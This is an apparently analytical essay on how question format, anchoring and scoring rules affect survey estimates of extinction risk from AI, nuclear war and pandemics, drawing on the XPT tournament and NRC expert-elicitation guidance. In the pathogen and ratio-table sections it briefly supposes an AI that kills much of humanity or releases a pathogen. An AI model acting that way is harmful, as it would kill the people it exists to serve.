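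Disagreement can also shrink without a change of format. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The respondents then saw one another's forecasts and the results of a trial in which chatbots had failed to make novices better at laboratory work. When 65 of them answered again, the median was 0.2% and the range was much narrower.

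However, a hazard that splits opinion may seem more format-sensitive than one that doesn't, because a divided group's median is easily moved. The graduates in the public sample may have been more divided about AI than about nuclear weapons. Their nonzero answers were about as spread out for AI as for nuclear weapons, but when the zeros are counted, the middle half of the answers covered a much wider range for AI. That would happen if more than a quarter of them typed 0% for AI and fewer than a quarter did for nuclear weapons. This possible difference in disagreement is another reason to compare individual shifts as well as medians.

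### AI and the other risks in the public sample

The only direct evidence on whether AI estimates are unusually sensitive to format comes from the public sample. Its median for extinction from any cause fell by 5.88 orders of magnitude, and its median for AI fell by slightly less, 5.78.

This is a weak test, because extinction from any cause includes extinction from AI. If respondents thought mostly about AI when they estimated the total, the two medians would move together however the format affected estimates for other hazards. A crude correction is to subtract the AI median from the total median. In the percentage format, 5% minus 2% leaves 3% for everything except AI. In the 1-in-X format, 1 in 15 million minus 1 in 30 million leaves 1 in 30 million. The remainder falls by a factor of 900,000, or 5.95 orders of magnitude, which is again slightly more than the fall for AI. Medians can't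 strictly be subtracted like this, but the result doesn't suggest that AI estimates are unusually sensitive to format.

A comparison with nuclear weapons would be much better. However, where the institute reports the drop, it gives medians in the 1-in-X format for only these two risks, and none for nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or natural pathogens. The missing nuclear figure could settle the matter for this sample:

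| Nuclear median in the 1-in-X format, if it were | Fall from 2%, in orders of magnitude | Extra sensitivity of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 300,000 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 in 30 million | 5.8 | 0 |
| 1 in 3 billion | 7.8 | −2.0 |

The middle row seems the best guess because the graduates rated the two hazards equally likely when they answered in percentages, and the format hardly changed the ratio of the AI estimate to the total. The sample was also large enough to measure this well. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*, 478 of the graduates gave a percentage for nuclear extinction.

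### Anchors and the chance of nuclear war

Experiments from the Cold War show that people's estimates of nuclear risk are easy to change. In the textbook chapter *Anchoring and Adjustment*, the psychologist Scott Plous notes that most research on anchoring had used topics that people knew or cared little about, such as the share of African countries in the United Nations. Nuclear war was a good test of whether anchoring would also occur with a subject that people had thought about and feared. Between January 1985 and May 1987, Plous gave several versions of a survey to more than 2,000 people.

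Some respondents first said whether the chance of a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union was greater or less than 1%. Others answered the same question with 90% (99% in one version) instead of 1%. Both groups then gave their best estimate as an exact percentage. A third group gave an estimate without seeing a number first.

In every version, people who had seen 1% gave lower estimates than the third group, and people who had seen 90% or 99% gave higher ones. Whether Plous asked for the chance that a war would happen or that it wouldn't made no significant difference. The effect also didn't seem to depend on how much people knew about nuclear issues or how worried they were.

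The chapter calls the influence strong but gives no averages. The 1978 study of causes of death allows a rough guess at its size. In that study, the typical estimate shifted by about a fifth of the distance between the anchors, measured in orders of magnitude. Here the anchors, 1% and 90%, are almost two orders of magnitude apart, so the same proportion would make the high-anchor group's estimates about two and a half times the low-anchor group's. The true figure could be quite different, because people know more about causes of death than about the odds of a nuclear war.

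Everyone in these surveys answered in percentages, so Plous tested the effect of a supplied number, not of the 1-in-X format. The surveys also covered only nuclear war. They show that a supplied number can shift nuclear estimates, but not whether it would shift AI estimates more. A modern version could randomly assign each person to estimate the chance of extinction from AI or from nuclear war, after seeing 1%, 90% or no number. It could also include much smaller anchors, such as 1 in a million, because both original anchors were in the range people normally express as percentages.

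If concern about nuclear war and knowledge of it didn't protect people from format effects in the 1980s, expertise in AI may not protect people today. Still, being familiar with nuclear issues is different from having already settled on a probability. Plous's respondents may have had many opinions about the arms race without ever having estimated the probability of nuclear war.

### Do nuclear estimates follow the death toll?

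Nuclear surveys also differ in what they count as a catastrophe. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters together with the Open Nuclear Network, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear risk. They defined a catastrophe as nuclear weapons killing at least 10 million people, and asked for its probability by 2045, a century after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The XPT's threshold was about 80 times as high:

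| Survey | Deaths required | Deadline | Nuclear experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Nuclear Network study | 10 million | 2045 | 5% | 1% |
| XPT | Over 10% of humanity (about 800 million) | 2050 | 3.4% | 1.83% |

Destroying a few large cities could kill 10 million people, but a war that killed everyone in the United States and Russia would fall well short of 800 million deaths. The XPT's 800-million-death event should therefore be much less likely than the other study's 10-million-death event. Yet the XPT's superforecasters gave the larger event almost twice the probability that the other study's superforecasters gave the smaller one.

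The XPT covered about 28 years compared with 21, but that explains little. At a constant yearly risk, 1.83% over 28 years is about 1.4% over 21, which is still higher than 1%. The groups also contained different people, and the XPT took place soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The experts' medians are at least in the right order, but they differ by a factor of only 1.5, or about 2 after the same adjustment for time, and the XPT had just 13 nuclear experts.

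One possible explanation is scope neglect, the tendency to respond to the kind of disaster and pay little attention to its size. A respondent who reads "nuclear catastrophe" may picture an all-out war and estimate the chance of that, whether the question defines the catastrophe as 10 million deaths or 800 million.

People pay more attention to the death toll when they see several in one survey. The XPT asked about three levels of nuclear disaster by 2030:

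| Event by 2030 | Public | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear weapon kills more than 1,000 people in a single event | 7% | 4% |
| Nuclear weapons kill over 10% of humanity within five years | 4% | 0.5% |
| Nuclear weapons cause human extinction | 1% | 0.001% |

The superforecasters' estimate for extinction is a 4,000th of their estimate for a single deadly use, while the public's is a seventh. The required number of deaths grows by a factor of 800,000 between the first two rows, but the public's estimate falls by less than half. If these graduates meant their estimates literally, they believed that if a nuclear weapon killed a thousand people this decade, there was a better than even chance that nuclear weapons would kill hundreds of millions. The more likely explanation seems to be that many of them wanted to say "unlikely" for all three and picked a slightly smaller number each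 time, although some may believe that any use would lead to all-out war.

These differences aren't format sensitivity, because they are between different events. But people who use numbers this loosely will probably also do so when the format changes. The public seems to use numbers loosely even for nuclear weapons, which have existed for almost 80 years.

The superforecasters' answers also show that the definition matters less for AI than for the other hazards. These are their medians for 2100, when the event was the death of over 10% of humanity and when it was extinction:

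| Hazard | Over 10% of humanity | Extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 6 |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 54 |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 80 |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 560 |

It makes sense that estimates of catastrophe and extinction are closer together for AI than for nuclear war or pandemics. A nuclear war or a plague would leave survivors on remote islands and in the Arctic, and nothing would hunt them down, whereas an AI that had set out to kill a tenth of humanity might go on to kill the rest. Confusing catastrophe with extinction would therefore put an estimate off by a factor of 54 for nuclear weapons but only 6 for AI.

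### Pandemics

Pandemics offer a different check because people can estimate the frequency of some of them from history. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that forecasters in the tournament considered how often a natural disease had killed more than 1% of humanity within five years. Most teams settled on a yearly rate of about 0.3% to 0.35%, and several noted that this would imply a chance of roughly 20–24% by 2100. Their actual estimates were much lower. The superforecasters' median was 3.63%, about a sixth of the historical figure, and the biological-risk experts' median was 8.14%.

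The gap between a survey estimate and a historical rate for the same event isn't necessarily an error. Most of the forecasters deliberately lowered the historical rate because they thought vaccines, antibiotics and disease surveillance had made such a pandemic less likely. Teams also suggested different historical rates, from 0.1% to 0.5% a year, depending on which centuries and epidemics they counted. Over 78 years, those rates give probabilities from 7.5% to 32%. The experts' median is just inside that range and the superforecasters' is below it.

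History is less useful for estimating nuclear risk. Forecasters estimating the chance that a nuclear weapon kills more than 1,000 people could count Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one event or two in 77 years. One event implies a chance of about 10% over eight years, and two imply about 19%. The superforecasters said 4% for roughly that period, and some of them dismissed the bombings as a product of a world war that was unlikely to be repeated. The count for a nuclear catastrophe is zero, so some forecasters used the rule of three, by which an event that has not happened in n years has a yearly probability of at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. With n = 77, the limit is 3.9% a year, or about 95% by 2100, which is too high to rule out most estimates. One team told the institute that using different base rates changed its estimates by an order of magnitude or more.

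The XPT also asked participants for the number of biological attacks they expected by 2050, rather than the probability of one, a format it didn't use for extinction. The experts expected 3.4 biological weapons attacks that killed more than 1,000 people. For attacks that killed more than 100,000, their median was zero, both for governments and for other groups. Yet the biological-risk experts gave a 3% chance of an engineered pathogen killing over 10% of humanity, and a 1% chance of one causing extinction by 2100.

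These answers can be consistent. The disaster could come after 2050, or it could start with an accidental escape from a laboratory or a release by an AI. Williams raises the last possibility, and also suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular causes. The question's format could also have contributed. Someone who thinks there is a 3% chance of one huge attack, and no chance of two, should answer 0.03. Someone who takes the question to mean "how many will there be?" will answer 0, because that is the most likely number. The superforecasters' medians were 0.15 for governments and 0.038 for other groups, so at least half of them didn't answer 0. A direct test would ask a random half of a group for the probability of at least one attack and the other half for the expected number of attacks, with the same death toll and deadline.

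Pathogen estimates were also less stable than AI estimates when the format stayed the same. The institute asked about extinction from pathogens before and after the tournament. Both groups' medians for natural pathogens fell by about a factor of ten, as did the superforecasters' median for engineered ones. The medians for extinction from AI fell by factors of only 2 for AI experts and 1.3 for superforecasters, even after months of argument about the subject. Some of the change for pathogens may be due to people dropping out, since only 7 of the 14 biological-risk experts and 73 of the 89 superforecasters answered the second survey.

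Specialist surveys on pandemics are too small to test formats properly. *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics* describes a 2026 survey by Sabra and colleagues, in which 13 of the 25 experienced biosecurity experts invited took part. Seven of the 13 considered themselves highly knowledgeable about weapons made with synthetic biology. With so few people split between two formats, a survey could detect only a very large effect. The participants were slightly more concerned about natural pathogens than engineered ones, while the XPT's experts thought engineered pathogens were 100 times as likely as natural ones to cause extinction. Both groups could be right, because a natural pandemic is a more familiar danger and could be terrible without killing everyone.

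### Which hazard the public fears most

The public's ranking of AI and nuclear war changes completely with the question:

| Survey | Question | Nuclear | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT public sample, 2022 | Median probability of extinction by 2100 | 2% | 2% |
| YouGov, 2023 | Share who think it somewhat or very likely to end the human race | 70% | 44% |
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | Share who pick it as the most likely cause of extinction | 42% | 4% |

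The hazards are equal in the first row, while nuclear war is higher by a factor of 1.6 in the second and by a factor of more than ten in the third. The respondents also differed, since the first survey covered only graduates. But the same group of people could easily produce all three results.

The XPT asked for a probability, while YouGov, a polling company, counted the people who called an outcome at least "somewhat likely." That phrase might mean 60% to one person and 5% to another. The YouGov question also had no time limit, so a respondent could have been thinking of the next thousand years. When YouGov asked about extinction from any cause within the next 100 years, only 34% called it somewhat or very likely, half the share who said so about nuclear war alone with no deadline.

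Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had people choose a single cause from a list, which can turn a tiny difference in estimates into a large difference in votes. If everyone put the chance of extinction at 2.1% from nuclear war and 2% from AI, everyone would choose nuclear war. So the result of 42% for nuclear war and 4% for AI doesn't mean that people think nuclear war is ten times as dangerous. It could also reflect which disaster comes to mind first, since people have seen decades of films and news about nuclear war.

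Leaving out the list changes the result again. According to Rethink Priorities, the Existential Risk Observatory asked Americans and Dutch people to write down the three most likely causes of extinction by 2100. About 7% of the Americans and 11% of the Dutch included AI, which is low given that each person could name three causes. People who read a list see hazards they would not have thought of, so some of the 44% in YouGov's poll may have been considering extinction from AI for the first time.

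YouGov's respondents also ranked AI seventh of nine threats, below an asteroid impact. Forecasters who start from the record of past impacts give asteroids a far lower probability than AI, so a ranking based on phrases such as "somewhat likely" can't reliably replace probabilities. Perhaps people judge how likely a big asteroid would be to end humanity if it hit, without considering how likely it is to hit.

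The superforecasters' ranking of AI and nuclear risk also depended on the question. They thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, but that AI was five times as likely to cause extinction. When the institute asked how they would spend an extra $10,000 on reducing such risks, they gave AI the largest share. When it asked after the tournament how they would divide $50 billion if the world were spending nothing on these risks, they gave nuclear risk the largest share. The two answers about money are compatible, since AI could deserve less in total and still be more neglected. But someone could quote these results selectively to claim that superforecasters worry more about AI, or that they worry more about nuclear war.

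### Reasons to expect a difference

The best argument that AI estimates are more format-sensitive is that forecasters have so little evidence to base them on, so a change of format can shift their answers more. Nuclear forecasters can count warheads, past uses and near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis, and the XPT's forecasters used near misses to estimate how often a crisis might end in war. Nobody has a comparable record for AI systems that try to kill everyone.

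AI risk is also harder to define. People broadly agree on what a nuclear explosion is. But they may disagree about whether an engineered plague counts as an AI disaster if a terrorist used a chatbot to design it, or whether humanity has lost control if it hands over power willingly. Different formats could bring different versions of the event to mind. People may think of a broad class of bad outcomes when asked for a percentage, but of a specific and bizarre one when shown a list of freak accidents.

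However, the records for nuclear weapons and pandemics include nothing close to extinction. The bombing of two cities is weak evidence about whether a nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, would kill the last survivors. Some forecasters in the XPT thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that a global war would. A plague that killed 1% of humanity is similarly weak evidence about one that kills everybody. People have to guess the probability of extinction from any man-made hazard, so it may be better to distinguish these hazards from natural ones such as asteroids, whose frequency scientists can measure.

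Many people also already have an estimate of AI risk. People in the technology industry often ask each other for their "p(doom)", their probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, and the answer is nearly always a percentage. The XPT's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, and four of them were 5%. Someone who has already adopted that figure should be less affected by the format. People rarely share personal estimates of nuclear extinction, so they may have to invent one when asked, which gives the format more influence.

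Having a number ready would mainly reduce format effects among people who follow the debate. Most of the graduates in the public sample probably had no number ready for AI or nuclear war, and the lack of evidence about AI might matter more for them. So AI estimates could be more format-sensitive than nuclear estimates among the public, but less so among specialists. A study would need to test both groups to detect this difference.

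## Which format gives more accurate answers?

When the same people say 5% and then 1 in 15 million, at least one of the two answers is wrong. With most forecasts, we could wait to see which answer was closer. But forecasts of extinction can be scored only if extinction hasn't happened, so an answer of 0% always gets the best score. A forecaster who only wanted a good score would answer 0% whatever they believed.

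Humanity's survival to 2100 would also be very weak evidence for the lower estimate of extinction risk. A forecaster who said 1 in 15 million gave survival a probability of almost 100%, and one who said 5% gave it 95%, so survival would favour the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.05.

Even forecasts of less drastic events can take decades to check. *Long range subjective probability* uses forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about changes to national borders and to countries' status as nuclear powers. Researchers couldn't score all of them until 2022.

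### How little one outcome reveals

Forecasts of rare events with early deadlines are easier to check but still hard to score. Tournaments often use the squared error, which is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't). When nothing happens, a forecast of 1% has a squared error of 0.0001, and a forecast of 1 in a million has a squared error of almost zero. The scores differ by only about 0.0001, although one forecast is 10,000 times the other. Forecasts of 60% and 70% for an event that happens have squared errors of 0.16 and 0.09, a difference about 700 times as large.

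Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose switching to a logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The best possible score is 0, and worse forecasts get more negative scores.

| Forecast | Squared error if nothing happens | Squared error if the event happens | Log score if nothing happens | Log score if the event happens |
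|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00000001 | 0.9998 | −0.0001 | −9.2 |
| 1 in a million | almost 0 | 0.999998 | −0.000001 | −13.8 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | minus infinity |

If an event happens, the squared error penalizes a person who called it impossible only slightly more than one who said 1%. The logarithmic score gives the first person an infinite penalty, which no later forecasts can offset. That gives people a strong reason not to type 0, and to think about whether they mean 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million. But rare events nearly always don't happen, and then the logarithmic scores for 1% and 1 in a million differ by only 0.01.

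### How many questions would be enough?

Asking a large number of similar questions can make up for how little each one reveals. Suppose one forecaster gives every event on a list the probability p, another gives every event a lower probability q, and none of the events happen. The number of questions needed before the evidence favours the second forecaster by 20 to 1 is:

n = ln(20) / ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

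| Forecasts compared | Questions needed, if no event happens |
|---|---|
| 5% and 1 in 15 million | about 60 |
| 1% and 1 in a million | about 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million | about 30,000 |
| 1 in a million and 1 in 30 million | about 3 million |

It is fairly easy to show that forecasters who habitually answer 5% or 1% for very rare events are guessing too high. If 1% were right, there would be a 95% chance of at least one event among 300 questions. But distinguishing one tiny probability from another takes far more questions than any tournament could include.

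The questions also have to be independent. Three hundred questions about whether particular countries will suffer a nuclear attack this year wouldn't be, because a single war could decide many of them. If even one of the 300 events happens, the result can reverse. The forecaster who said 1% gave that event 10,000 times the probability that the other did, so the evidence overall would favour 1% by about 500 to 1.

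Scores from the XPT don't help to choose a format, because they compare groups of people rather than ways of asking the same question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) explain that superforecasting research relied on questions that resolved quickly because it aimed to help intelligence analysts. They acknowledge that it is unclear how far its methods improve judgments of rare, high-impact events.

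Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock also suggest a way to reward forecasters without waiting for the outcome. In reciprocal scoring, two teams of highly accurate forecasters each try to predict the other team's median. This may encourage careful thought, but it can't show which format is more accurate. Both teams might tend to say 1% when they answer in percentages and 1 in a million when they fill in the X in "1 in X". If so, each team would get an excellent score by predicting 1% in the first format and 1 in a million in the second.

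### The 1977 study of extreme odds

Psychologists have tested extreme probability estimates on questions with known answers. In *Knowing with Certainty* (1977), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people general-knowledge questions and had them pick the more common of two causes of death in the United States. People then judged how likely each of their answers was to be right. When they gave this judgment as a probability and said they were certain, they were wrong about a fifth of the time.

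For the causes of death, people gave odds, so they could express as much confidence as they liked:

| Odds people gave of being right | Share that should have been right | Share that were right | Odds that would have been accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 | 99% | 73% | about 3 to 1 |
| 10,000 to 1 up to 1,000,000 to 1 | at least 99.99% | 85–90% | about 6 to 1 up to 9 to 1 |

When participants gave odds of 10,000 to 1 or more that an answer was right, at least one answer in ten was wrong. If the odds had been accurate, no more than about one in 10,000 would have been. About 30% of participants gave odds of more than 50 to 1 that homicide killed more Americans than suicide, although suicide killed more. Participants were still overconfident when the researchers explained odds more carefully, and they were willing to bet money on their answers.

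People were right more often when they gave odds of a million to one than when they gave odds of 100 to 1, so the higher odds carried some information. But the odds rose by a factor of 10,000 while the error rate fell by a factor of less than three. The format let people use larger numbers to mean "even more sure", but they didn't know enough to justify those numbers.

A person who uses the 1-in-X format to put extinction from AI at 1 in 30 million is giving odds of 30 million to 1 that it won't happen. If people who say "a million to one" about causes of death are wrong one time in ten, we shouldn't assume that the public had good grounds for its figure of 1 in 30 million.

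The study doesn't show that percentages are better, though, because people who said they were certain were badly overconfident too. Choosing between two causes of death also differs from estimating the chance of a strange event. Someone who has read a lot of news stories about murder may wrongly think it is more common than suicide, but can still safely give enormous odds against winning a lottery. In the same researchers' 1978 study of deaths, people made the opposite error and greatly overestimated the rarest causes. So people can give numbers that are too extreme when they judge their own knowledge and not extreme enough when they estimate how often something happens.

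### Testing formats on events with known rates

Researchers can check an estimate without waiting for an outcome if they already know how often the event happens. If the lifetime chance of death by lightning is 1 in 300,000, they can tell from a single answer of 1 in 3,000 that the person overestimated the risk a hundredfold.

Researchers can test question formats on unlikely events whose true probability is known. Karger gave Rodriguez and Harris the example of being killed by lightning or a falling fridge. Researchers can ask for that probability in different ways and compare the answers with the true figure. They could then use the most accurate format for questions about extinction, where nobody can check the answers. Pavel Atanasov's experiment on unlikely events is based on this idea.

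Some formats did better in the early data, but Karger said the team didn't even know whether people are more accurate when they answer off the cuff or when they think hard. No results seem to have been published, which is a pity because this experiment comes closer than any other to showing which format to use.

A test like this could easily mislead if it only included very rare events. Suppose people know nothing about any of the events, and say 1% for everything in one format and 1 in 100,000 for everything in another. The second format would look far more accurate for deaths from lightning strikes, insect stings and falling furniture, and the first would look far more accurate for common causes of death, even though neither helped people tell common dangers from rare ones.

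A fair test therefore needs events across the whole range of probabilities, including some between 1% and 20%. Researchers should check whether people's answers rise and fall with the true rates, and how far off they are on average. They would hope to see improvements like Rodriguez's on bee stings, but across many people and events.

Even if one format clearly gave more accurate answers about familiar risks, it might not work as well for extinction. People know something about lightning and furniture, and a good format may help them turn that knowledge into a number. Nobody has seen an AI cause human extinction, so people have much less relevant knowledge to recall.

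### Can anyone be sure enough to say 1 in 30 million?

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that we can't take a very small estimate at face value if the reasoning behind it is more likely than that to be wrong. Suppose a scientific report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the chance if the report's argument is sound, and the overall chance also depends on what happens if it isn't:

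P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. In the example, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, nearly all of it from the possibility of a flawed argument. This is about 1,000 times the report's estimate.

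Mistakes are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug in about 1–2% of the cases studied, even though lives depend on it. In 1954, an American nuclear test called Castle Bravo released the energy of 15 million tonnes of TNT instead of the expected 4 to 8 million, because scientists had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium.

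One of their examples is an estimate of the risk of destroying the Earth. Physicists had calculated that a particle accelerator in the United States had less than a 2 in a billion chance per year of producing a dangerous form of matter. The accelerator ran for five years before other researchers noticed a flaw in the argument. The argument relied partly on the fact that the Earth and other bodies have survived natural collisions, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. The corrected estimate was even lower, so the conclusion held.

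The same formula can be applied to the public's median of 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. Suppose that figure is right if a person's reasons for dismissing the danger are sound:

| Chance that the reasons are flawed | Chance of extinction if they are | Overall chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |
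| 10% | 1% | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | 1 in a million | about 1 in 8 million |

If there is a 1% chance that the reasons for an estimate of 1 in 30 million are flawed, the overall probability of extinction can stay near that figure only if the probability given flawed reasons is below about 1 in 300,000. It is hard to see how anyone could know that. The XPT's AI experts gave a median estimate of 3%, so anyone who still says 1 in 30 million after hearing this must think the chance that the experts' figure is right is less than 1 in 900,000.

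Ord and colleagues argue that when a risk estimate is close to zero, a flaw in it is more likely to mean that the true risk is higher than lower, because almost any alternative is higher. They also point out that some tiny probabilities are well founded. Running a lottery, for example, requires correctly predicting probabilities below one in a million. This is possible because we know how a lottery works, and the chance that we have misunderstood it is also tiny.

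A more serious difficulty is that the graduates didn't present an argument or a calculation. If they meant 1 in 30 million as their overall belief, it should already include the chance that they are wrong, and correcting it again would count that chance twice. But the institute asked them for one number after showing them a list of rare events, and probably few of them considered how often they are wrong.

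The argument also doesn't show that 2% is right. It gives a reason for an estimate higher than 1 in 30 million, but how much higher depends on the chance of extinction if the reasons for that low figure are flawed, and people have to estimate that chance too. Someone who gives it as a percentage may say 1%, so the format could affect this estimate as well.

### Do percentages turn every small risk into 1%?

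Percentages may instead make people overestimate anything unlikely. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested that 0.1% feels like a low estimate, while 1 in 1,000 feels high. A person who wants to sound sceptical may stop at 0.1% or 1% without considering anything smaller. If they use only whole percentages and don't want to say 0, the lowest answer they can give is 1%.

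Asking people about a rare catastrophe may itself raise their estimates of its probability. Karger and colleagues note that people tend to give too much weight to tiny probabilities when a question draws attention to them, and to ignore them otherwise. If so, every survey about extinction is biased upward, whatever its format.

Asking about many unlikely disasters exposes the problem. If someone gives a 1% chance this century to each of 100 unrelated ways humanity could end, their answers imply a 63% chance that at least one of them happens. Very few people believe that, so most of the 1% answers must be too high.

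We can also check estimates for natural disasters against history. Our species has existed for roughly 3,000 centuries. If nature had a 1% chance of wiping us out each century, the chance of getting this far would have been about 1 in 12 trillion. Only survivors can look back on their history, which weakens this argument, as it did for the particle accelerator, but 1% per century still seems far too high. The XPT's participants answered in percentages and put the risk from natural causes at only about 0.004% by 2100, so the format doesn't make people answer as high as 1% when they have data to guide them. We have no similar historical check for AI, which is why the worry is greatest there.

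Some evidence also suggests that scales with too few options make forecasts less accurate. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum describes research on geopolitical forecasts by the psychologist Barbara Mellers, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and others, which found that putting forecasters' estimates into broader categories made them less accurate. The best forecasters lost the most accuracy. According to Friedman, more precise numbers helped especially with very rare events.

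This is a good argument against an answer box that accepts only whole percentages. It is weaker evidence for the 1-in-X format, because a percentage box that accepts decimals allows the same precision. The evidence also comes from forecasters who had thought about their numbers, and extra decimal places don't help someone who has no idea whether the answer is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million.

### What the guidance recommends

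Engineers had to ask experts about rare disasters long before anyone surveyed the public about AI. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees nuclear power plants, relies on experts' estimates when there have been too few accidents to calculate a rate. The NRC's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024) collects lessons from several such projects.

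**Comparisons with known risks.** In one project, experts estimated how often a type of valve would develop a large internal leak, with typical rates of one per 100 million hours or lower. Most of them weren't used to such numbers, so the person running the workshop showed them a chart of Americans' lifetime odds of dying from various causes. The experts agreed that the chart made very low probabilities clearer and helped them with their estimates. They had also practised on questions with known answers, but those involved much larger probabilities. NRC concludes that practice questions should involve probabilities of about the same size as those the experts will estimate.

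In another project, experts estimated how often plant operators would make certain mistakes. Some gave no estimate when they thought the probability was very low, and one said of their own numbers, "I had no idea what they actually meant". After training on very low probabilities, the experts could explain their thinking and gave more consistent estimates.

These experts worked on real safety problems, so their difficulties suggest that professionals struggle with small numbers too, as the public does. But neither project randomly assigned experts to receive training, and NRC reports only that the estimates became more consistent, which doesn't show that they became more accurate. A chart of causes of death, for example, could make everyone's estimates agree by pulling them towards the same wrong number.

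NRC also recommends checking what an estimate implies about things people can observe. A leak rate of one per 100 million hours is hard to picture, but 100 valves running for 40 years add up to 35 million hours, which gives roughly a 30% chance of at least one leak. An engineer can compare that with experience. Extinction estimates can't be checked this way because we have no set of similar planets to compare with.

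**Splitting an event into steps.** Karger and colleagues recommend diagrams called conditional trees, in which forecasters estimate the chance of each step given the ones before it. Someone who thinks extinction from AI would take six steps, each with a 10% chance, arrives at one in a million without having to judge a probability that small. If each step has a 50% chance, the result is 1.6%.

When people estimate a disaster's probability by breaking it into steps, small errors multiply. A person who says 20% for each of six steps when 10% would be right gets an estimate 64 times too high. The estimate also depends on how finely they divide the story, and a single chain of steps leaves out every other way the disaster could happen.

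In experiments, splitting an event into parts can raise or lower estimates of its probability. The Dutch family doctors gave higher totals when a question named more of the possible illnesses. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) examines the opposite case, in which people judge an outcome as less likely after learning the probability of each pathway that leads to it. Ingendahl and colleagues reanalysed the original experiments and found that a small group of people who gave extremely low answers had caused much of the effect. Neither finding shows that splitting makes forecasts of extinction more accurate.

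**Logarithmic scales.** *The Improbability Scale* proposes replacing a small probability with the number of orders of magnitude it lies below certainty, so that one in a million becomes 6. On this scale, having a birthday tomorrow is 2.6, being struck by lightning this year is 5.4 and winning the Powerball jackpot is 8.1. The public's two medians for extinction caused by AI would be 1.7 and 7.5. A comment under *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts* similarly suggests that surveys ask for the order of magnitude first and a more exact figure afterwards.

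A logarithmic scale makes it as easy to answer one in a million as 1%, without typing a row of zeros. But no published study seems to have tested whether it makes estimates of very rare events more accurate. It may not, because people in Slovic and Monahan's experiments on violence chose their answers largely by position on the list. On a scale from 0 to 10, someone with no firm view might say 5 because it is in the middle, which would mean 1 in 100,000.

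Karger and colleagues also suggest letting forecasters choose their own cut-off points, for example by asking how many deaths a disaster would have to cause before its chance fell below 1% or 0.1%. This is a fixed-probability question about deaths instead of dates. Zhu and colleagues found the fixed-probability format more reliable but didn't show that it was more accurate. The NRC suggests asking for the highest and lowest plausible values before the best estimate, so that people don't anchor on their first guess. It says research strongly supports this order, though mainly for quantities such as temperatures or failure rates.

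If an expert's answers seem too scattered, NRC advises asking in a different format. Asking everyone in two formats would go further and show how much each person's answer depends on how the question is asked. It wouldn't show which answer was right, and there is no neutral way to combine them. The ordinary average of 5% and 1 in 15 million is 2.5%, while the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, is about 1 in 17,000. The choice of average would matter more than most disagreements about the risk itself, so it is safer to publish both answers.

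In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) suggests that policymakers needn't ask only for probabilities when there is so little evidence, and describes other ways to handle uncertainty about AI. Using these methods would avoid the choice between percentages and 1 in X, but anyone comparing the expected deaths from AI with those from asteroids would still need a number.
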